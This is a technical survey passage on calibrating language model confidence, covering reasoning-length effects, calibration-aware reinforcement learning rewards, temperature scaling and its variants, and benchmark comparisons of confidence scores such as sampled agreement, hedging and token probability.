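In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much a single DeepSeek model reasoned on 270 questions. They either allowed no reasoning or extended it by adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so better answers can't explain the gain in AUROC.

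The model remained overconfident. Its confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. Since 63% of its answers were right, its overall average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy. Reasoning had mainly improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" after the model had finished reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. This seems to conflict with Podolak and Verma's result, but most of their gain came from the first few hundred tokens. The first alternatives a model considers are probably more informative than later repetition.

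Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to discover its uncertainty by writing out possible answers. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini read the DeepSeek model's reasoning and estimate which answer it would give. The spread of these estimates predicted mistakes about as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851), but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. Cencerrado and colleagues' probes count against the claim that the model has no hidden confidence. Before the model wrote anything, they generally predicted success better than stated confidence did, so the information can be present even when the model fails to put it into words.

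### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtract its squared error:

reward = y − (c − y)²

As before, y is the correctness label. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². For an answer with p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

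The reward for correctness is essential because with only −(c − y)² as the reward, a model could get the maximum by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty would have a similar problem even with the reward for correctness. An answer with p = 0.5 would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model answers each question using several supplied paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other question sets.

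| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was 63.0% on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the new tasks. The ECEs were 0.37 and 0.46, which a model with those accuracies would get by stating almost 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, to 62.1%.

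The gain in calibration carried over only partly to the new tasks, where ECE was less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high, and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the new tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39.

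### Starting with too few confidence values

A reward can adjust only the confidence values that a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Most wrong answers also came with high confidence. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, since a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 0.55.

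To see why training doesn't easily fix this, suppose a model states value i with probability π_i. The push that training gives to the logit of that value is

π_i × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.30 from the Brier term alone is about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

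Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target confidence:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ × y

If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to separate correct from wrong responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues then choose equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that high values don't dominate. They train the model on the confidence target for every response, but on the reasoning only from correct responses, so that it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

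These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems, the domain it was trained in, and on eight other question sets:

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
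| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then that reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on the other tasks but worsened the ranking of answers. Combining it with the reward improved both. It also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reinforcement learning methods, without lowering average accuracy.

Calibration again transferred only partly to other tasks. With the combined training, the average Brier score on those tasks was 0.232, at an average accuracy of 45.7%. Always stating 45.7% confidence would give at most about 0.248 on the pooled answers if the sets counted equally, and stating each set's own accuracy could lower the score further. Checking such a model's confidence on a new kind of question still requires graded answers.

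## Temperature scaling: correcting scores with one fitted number

Many confidence scores rank answers usefully but are too high. Temperature scaling corrects them with a single number, T, fitted on answers already graded as right or wrong. It does not change the model.

### The formula

If z_k is the logit of option k, temperature scaling replaces the ordinary softmax with

new P(k) = e^(z_k / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

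Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 brings them closer together, and with K options they all approach 1/K as T grows. Lowering T below 1 pushes them apart, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

The method doesn't require the original logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising:

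new P(k) = P(k)^(1/T) / Σ P(j)^(1/T)

With two options, such as "True" and "False", temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2.5 gives 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76.

| Score before | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after, T = 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

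Raising T always increases the entropy of the probabilities for a given question, unless they are already equal. Mattei and Loureiro also note that, among all sets of probabilities with the same entropy, the scaled ones are closest to the originals as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By this measure, temperature scaling is the smallest change that gives a chosen amount of uncertainty.

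Sampling temperature applies the same division while the model is writing, so it changes the answers, and its effect over a whole text is less predictable. In a two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy of the pair from 1.05 to 1.08, because the model then more often picks the first token that leaves the second uncertain. For written answers, it is therefore simpler to scale one finished score, such as P(True), than to divide the logits of every token.

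### Fitting T

The usual choice of T minimises the negative log likelihood on N labelled questions:

loss(T) = −(1/N) Σ ln P_T(correct option)

For P(True), the options are "True" and "False", and the correctness label determines which is the right one. The researcher must fit the temperature on questions that are separate from both the model's training questions and those later used to report calibration.

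Suppose a model gives every answer a P(True) of 0.95 and 76% of the answers are right. The loss is lowest when the scaled score is 0.76, so T is about 2.5. If T is fitted on 100 answers, its 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 1.8 to 4.2. With 1,000 answers, the interval narrows to about 2.3 to 2.9.

The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search for the minimum can't get stuck at a false one. Guo and colleagues found T in about ten steps, or a fraction of a second. At the minimum, the average loss equals the expected loss if the correct options were drawn from the scaled probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro describe another method, which chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy.

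The fit fails if the model makes no mistakes on the fitting set. Lowering T then always reduces the loss, so T goes to 0 and every answer gets a confidence of 1. This can easily happen when the set is small. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can't increase confidence, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

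T also depends on what counts as the correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tests classifiers on items that many people labelled, often differently. For BERT-type language models judging how two sentences relate, the T that best matched the spread of human labels was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the T fitted to single labels. A model can therefore be calibrated against single labels and still be far more certain than people are.

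### Limits

Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the top option and the accuracy don't change. With two options, the scores of answers to different questions also stay in the same order, so AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve don't change.

With more options, the order across questions can change. These two questions have four options each:

| Question | Option probabilities | Top option after scaling, T = 2 |
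|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.58, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.48 |

Before scaling, the model was slightly more confident on the first question than on the second. After scaling, it is less confident on the first, because a higher T shifts more probability to three moderately likely alternatives than to one strong alternative and two very weak ones. Temperature scaling can therefore change the order of questions by confidence, which can raise or lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

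In the two-option case, no T can move a score across 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive T doesn't change their sign. If a model rates all its answers 0.8 but only 40% are right, raising T can only bring the scores down towards 0.5, which is still 10 percentage points above the accuracy.

Platt scaling, an older method, adds a constant:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × log-odds + b))

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Suppose a model rates half its answers 0.80 and half 0.95, and 40% of the first group and 70% of the second are right:

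| Original score | Share correct | Temperature scaling, T = 5.8 | Platt scaling, a = 0.80, b = −1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The constant lets Platt scaling match both groups. The constant can also turn a P(True) above 0.5 into one below it, which matters if 0.5 is the threshold for accepting an answer. Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive. Neither method can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

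Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to more than two options. It multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each result. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes the top option, so any more flexible method that always keeps the model's answer must be nonlinear.

### Scaling P(True) and stated probabilities

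For P(True), one divides the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" by T. For a stated confidence c, the formula is

new c = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

A stated confidence of 100% stays at 100% whatever T is, so one has to cap the replies slightly below 100% before fitting, and the choice of cap can greatly change the scaled score. With T = 2.5, a cap of 0.99 turns a reply of 100% into 0.86, while 0.999 turns it into 0.94. Refitting T for each cap reduces this difference, but a paper should still report the cap.

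For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can likewise either scale the probabilities of all the letters or treat the chosen letter's probability as a yes-or-no score and scale that. If the chosen letter has a probability of 0.90 and three others share the rest equally, T = 2.5 lowers it to 0.55 by the first method and 0.71 by the second. A value of T is therefore meaningful only with the formula used to apply it.

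Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, study a related mistake. They ask models for a probability for every label, such as 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative". Someone who puts these numbers into the softmax as if they were logits gets 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 1, this "re-softmax" can never give any label more than

e / (K − 1 + e)

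When softmax is applied directly to stated probabilities at T = 1, a label stated at 100% gets only 0.73 with two labels, 0.35 with six and 0.04 with 60. The fitted T then has to be low to undo this flattening. On film reviews, the fitted T was 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence, even though the stated probabilities were overconfident.

Taking the logarithm of each stated probability first fixes this and gives the power formula above. Adding a constant to all the logarithms doesn't change the result. Some models state probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the formula also renormalises these. A stated probability of 0 has no logarithm, so it needs to be replaced with a small positive value.

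Wang and colleagues tested this on three models, sampling at temperature 0. The cells show ECE before and after scaling, with the fitted T in brackets.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0.037 → 0.031 (1.12) | 0.052 → 0.010 (0.64) | 0.034 → 0.018 (1.39) |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 0.071 → 0.033 (1.26) | 0.078 → 0.039 (0.83) | 0.169 → 0.049 (1.75) |
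| Spoken commands, 60 labels | 0.145 → 0.072 (1.53) | 0.111 → 0.078 (1.67) | 0.153 → 0.100 (1.65) |

ECE fell in all nine cases, but for Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, the negative log likelihood worsened from 2.11 to 2.30. The fitted T for the same model was below 1 on two tasks and well above 1 on the third, so T depends on the task as well as the model.

### Early results

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician D. R. Cox had already used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes were calibrated. A fitted value of 1 meant the probabilities needed no correction.

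Guo and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, measuring ECE with 15 bins:

| Data | Network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | ResNet 110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet 50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.211 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | DenseNet 161 | 0.063 | 0.020 | Fit failed |
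| News articles, 20 topics | DAN 3 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Matrix scaling can do everything temperature scaling can, so its poor results come from overfitting. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the fitting set for CIFAR-100 had only 5,000 images. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. They concluded that the networks' miscalibration was simple enough for one number to correct most of it. Temperature scaling increased ECE only on a set of Reuters articles, where ECE was already below 0.01 and rose slightly.

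Part of their explanation for the overconfidence was that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log likelihood on test images got worse.

Kadavath and colleagues applied a temperature of 2.5 to a model trained on human preferences, which largely corrected its calibration on three separate evaluations. Because one value worked on all three, post-training seems to have acted much like dividing the base model's logits by a number below 1. A test of gender bias was consistent with this, since the post-trained model scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that one temperature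 can't repair.

### Temperatures that vary by token or task

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single T works poorly for language models. Most tokens in a response are routine, so a T fitted to all of them depends little on the few that contain the answer. Their method adds one layer that takes the model's last hidden state as input and predicts a separate temperature for every token. The ranking of possible tokens at each position doesn't change, so the most likely token stays the same.

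They trained the layer on general instructions and responses. When the model's top token matches the response, the loss rewards confidence in it, and when it doesn't match, the loss pulls the probabilities towards equality. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Test | No scaling | Single T | T for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
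| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The single T is a weak baseline here because Xie and colleagues fitted it on the same general responses, not on graded answers to the test tasks. The table therefore doesn't show that adaptive temperatures beat ordinary temperature scaling when labels are available. Much of the gain also came from the new loss. For the 7B model on MMLU, the adaptive layer had an ECE of 0.226 with the ordinary loss and 0.125 with the new one, compared with 0.270 for the single T. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, the adaptive method had a worse Brier score than the single T (0.200 against 0.185).

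In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens that a large model checks, and the draft is more useful if its probabilities match the large model's. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) finds that choosing the ideal temperature for each token would help considerably, but that layers trained to predict those temperatures did no better than one global T, and sometimes slightly worse.

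Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict one temperature for each task. They train a small network on labelled data from several tasks. For a new task it needs only the questions. It reads the language model's internal features for each of the N questions, gives a number for each, and averages them:

T for the task = (1/N) Σ network output for question i

A penalty during training keeps T away from 0 and from very large values. Shen and colleagues report that their method calibrates better than competing methods and slows answers by only about 0.5%. A network trained with the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 70B version.

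Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per dataset worked better than one per question. This need not conflict with the results for token-level temperatures, because Shen and colleagues' single T fits the new task, while Xie and colleagues' single T came from unrelated text. Both results indicate that a T from unrelated data is often a poor choice, but they don't show whether temperatures should vary within a task.

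### Fitting without labels

Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so their probabilities might replace labels when fitting T. The simplest approach is to choose the T that makes the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's as closely as possible on unlabelled questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the post-trained model underconfident.

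Questions where the two models choose different options cause problems. Suppose the base model gives 0.6 to "False" and the post-trained model gives 0.9 to "True". No T can make "False" the more probable option for the post-trained model, so the closest match is 0.5 for each option, with T infinite. The base model's low confidence in "True" is also a poor guide to the post-trained model's accuracy, because post-training usually makes a model more accurate.

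Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions where the models agree. On these they minimise the KL divergence

Σ P_base(k) × ln(P_base(k) / P_T(k))

Here P_T is the post-trained model's scaled probability. These are the ECEs averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

| Model | No scaling | T without labels | T with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
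| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The label-free method matched ordinary temperature scaling, but the comparison favours the label-free method. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate T for each subject, and each subject has only a small labelled validation set, so the T fitted with labels was noisy.

The base model doesn't have to be the one the post-trained model was made from. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, depending on which of three small open base models was used. It was lowest with the best-calibrated of the three. The method also works with P(True), treating "Yes" and "No" as the two options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced Qwen2.5 32B's ECE from 0.310 to 0.052. The method still requires token probabilities from the post-trained model.

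Two later papers use the base model differently. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the questions where the models disagree but gives less weight to those where the base model strongly rejects the other model's answer. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model's confidence directly instead of fitting a temperature. It performed about as well as temperature scaling fitted with labels on TriviaQA and MMLU, but worse in the paper's other tests. All these methods depend on the base model being well calibrated on the new task, and checking that requires some labels.

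### When the test questions differ

Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test questions come from the same distribution. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They fitted T for four post-trained models either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The test covered school science, medicine and the subjects in MMLU.

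| Model | ECE before | T from similar questions | ECE | T from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

Fitting on similar questions worked well for every model. Fitting on Alpaca made calibration worse for Llama and Vicuna, because it gave a T below 1 and so raised scores that were already too high. For Mistral, T moved in the right direction but was still much too low. Alpaca's general instructions are very different from exam questions, so fitting on data closer to the test questions may do less damage. The values fitted on similar questions range from 1.42 to 6.44, so Kadavath and colleagues' 2.5 is not a safe default for other models.

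A change in difficulty alone can make a fitted T wrong. In Michael and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was badly overconfident on logic problems but underconfident on reading questions. If every answer had the average confidence for its set, the best T would be infinite for the logic problems and about 0.5 for the reading questions. A single T fitted to both sets would leave the model overconfident on the logic problems and underconfident on the reading questions.

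Jin and colleagues propose changing the model itself so that its calibration carries over better. Their "bilevel" method, CALM, solves two linked problems. The lower level trains the model's weights to predict the right tokens. The upper level adjusts a multiplier and a constant for every token in the vocabulary to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as uncertain as possible, while keeping the weights close to the lower level's best solution. The upper level needs no labels because it assumes the model is overconfident.

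| Model | Trained on Alpaca: temperature scaling | Trained on Alpaca: CALM | Trained on similar questions: temperature scaling | Trained on similar questions: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With Alpaca as the training data, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for three of the four models. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% with CALM, and its ECE over three repeated runs averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. With similar questions as the training data, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for all four models. It also took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours on one A100 processor. CALM is therefore mainly useful to someone who can retrain the model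 but has no graded answers from the task.

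## What comparisons of the methods on the same questions have found

Two studies had models reason before answering and compared agreement among sampled answers with other confidence scores. Both found agreement the best calibrated. Results differ across studies on how token probabilities compare with stated confidence, partly because the studies compute token probabilities from different parts of the reply.

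### Eighty models and hedging language

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. One prompt asked each model for a short step-by-step explanation, a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its answer if it was uncertain. Each reply gave three scores:

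- **Token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. Most of these tokens belong to the explanation, so the score says little about the letter itself.
- **Stated confidence** is the number the model wrote.
- **Hedging** is a score from 0 to 1 that a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave after reading the question and the reply with the stated number removed. Its prompt asked how certain the reply sounded and included examples, such as 0.8 for an answer that began "I think" and 0 for "I don't know".

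Averaged over all the models, hedging beat the second-best score by about 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Individual models varied a lot:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: hedging | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 0.215 | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.565 | 0.638 | 0.718 |
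| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 84.6% | – | 0.055 | 0.094 | – | 0.776 | 0.741 |

The advantage of hedging comes mostly from the weaker models. Among models with more than 75% accuracy, the average AUROC was 0.746 for stated confidence and 0.744 for hedging, and their average ECEs were also nearly equal.

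Tao and colleagues say the small models got this result partly because they often ignored the instructions. The judge gave replies that ignored the instructions low confidence scores, and many of those replies were also wrong. The scores therefore separated right answers from wrong ones without measuring how the model expressed doubt.

The judge's scores may also have depended on whether the replies were correct. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, received each question, and it answers 78.7% of MMLU-Pro correctly itself. It was instructed to rate only the certainty of the reply, but it may still have given lower scores when it detected an error in the explanation. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on sentences such as "their boss owns a blue car", each preceded by a phrase ranging from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". The scores rose with the strength of the phrase. Nobody could tell whether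 these sentences were true, so the check doesn't show how the judge scores replies to questions it can answer.

Another problem with reading hedges at face value is that models may not use them as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that, among the phrases GPT-4o used on SciQ, "I think" had a higher mean probability (0.71) than "almost certain" (0.68). In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human confidence ratings for hedging expressions and built a small tool that converts hedges into scores without a large judge model.

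Tao, Dong and colleagues also conclude that post-training improves all three scores, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence that it harms token probabilities. But their calibration results for token probability agree with that evidence. The ECE of token probability rose in all six pairs of Qwen3 base and post-trained models, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 for the 4B model, whose accuracy hardly changed. The ECE of stated confidence fell in all six.

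The tests on the Qwen3 models also included sampled agreement, measured as the share of ten further replies that gave the same letter. Agreement had the lowest ECE at every model size. For the 32B model without reasoning mode, its ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.149 for token probability, 0.218 for hedging and 0.228 for stated confidence. Agreement also had the highest AUROC for models of 8B and larger, but hedging had a higher AUROC than agreement for the smaller models.

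Tao and colleagues used one set of questions for the whole study. They dropped 17% of replies on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a score, and they dropped up to 5,000 replies from the smallest Qwen3 model.

### Scientific questions

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on open models. A later version is titled *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*.

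The first experiment measured letter probabilities for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter in most model families, though some Mistral models were exceptions. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread their probability more widely across the letters and were better calibrated, perhaps because they considered several options before choosing.

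Müller and colleagues argue, without testing it, that changing the temperature can't correct such extreme probabilities because the differences between very large logits are mostly noise. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling worked well on Mistral 7B, which was very overconfident, so the claim doesn't hold for every overconfident model.

The second experiment covered 12 post-trained models and eight sets of science and mathematics questions, with 250 questions from each. For multiple choice, the model saw one option at a time, reasoned about it and judged whether it was correct. Ten samples per prompt gave 685,000 responses in total. All the methods scored the same responses:

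- **P(True)** was close to 1 for many responses in several models, whether or not they were correct. Müller and colleagues suggest that the model commits itself to a line of reasoning before it judges the result.
- **Stated confidence** took a few high values and had no meaningful relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. It did somewhat better in the reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions.
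- **Sampled agreement** rose with accuracy on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions and was the best calibrated.
- **Claim-conditioned probability (CCP)** asks, for each token, how much of the probability of the likely alternatives would preserve the meaning. Multiplying these values over a long response drives the score towards 0. Even if every token scored 0.99, a response of 838 tokens, the average length on MMLU, would get 0.0002.

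The later version's formula and text differ on whether the agreement score counts the answer itself, which matters to anyone reproducing the score. The formula compares each answer with the other nine, so an answer that appears seven times out of ten scores 6/9, or 0.67. The text describes scores in steps of 0.1, which would give 0.70.

Müller and colleagues warn against using ECE alone, because high accuracy can hide uninformative scores. In one pair of their calibration plots, the score with no meaningful relation to correctness has the lower ECE. Its AUROC is only slightly worse than the informative score's, so adding AUROC wouldn't make the problem obvious either. They recommend looking at the plots as well.

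The later version also reports the correlation between the confidence and accuracy of the bins. A weakness of this statistic is that a bin with three answers counts as much as one with thousands.

### Token probabilities against "certain" and "uncertain"

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four post-trained models for short factual answers followed by "certain" or "uncertain". They compared this word with the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which they converted to a yes-or-no judgment using the threshold that worked best on a labelled fifth of the questions.

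Their main metric, alignment, is the share of answers that are either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. A method that calls every answer uncertain has an alignment equal to the model's error rate, and one that calls every answer certain has an alignment equal to the model's accuracy. The last column gives the higher of these two values.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Alignment: stated | Alignment: token | Alignment: best constant |
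|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 29.6% | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 29.9% | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Natural Questions | 40.2% | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Natural Questions | 42.3% | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.577 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent of a celebrity | 54.8% | 0.642 | 0.685 | 0.548 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Child of that parent | 15.4% | 0.724 | 0.859 | 0.846 |
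| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Parent of a celebrity | 57.8% | 0.620 | 0.767 | 0.578 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Child of that parent | 13.2% | 0.680 | 0.882 | 0.868 |

Token probability beat stated confidence in every row of the table. It had an advantage because its threshold was fitted on labels, and the best threshold differed considerably between question sets. But Ni and colleagues also found that token probability generally correlated more strongly with correctness when they didn't use a threshold.

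On the "child" questions, which ask about the same family facts in the less familiar direction, token probability beat calling everything uncertain by only about 0.014. On the parent questions, it beat the best strategy of giving every answer the same label by 0.137 and 0.189. Alignment was higher on the child questions mainly because the models were nearly always wrong and the fitted threshold rejected nearly everything. Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their own knowledge better on these less common questions, and that token probability gains the most, but the comparison with same-label strategies suggests otherwise.

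The two scores were only weakly related. Across models and question sets, their rank correlation was between 0.13 and 0.38.

### LM-Polygraph and the rank of P(True)

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, implemented 29 methods in one open-source program. Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the system rejects the least confident ones:

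PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

If the three areas are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90, the PRR is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A random score has a PRR of 0, and a negative value means the score is worse than random. Like AUROC, PRR measures discrimination and does not depend on the scale of the scores.

These are the results for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, grouped by the length of the output in characters:

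| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

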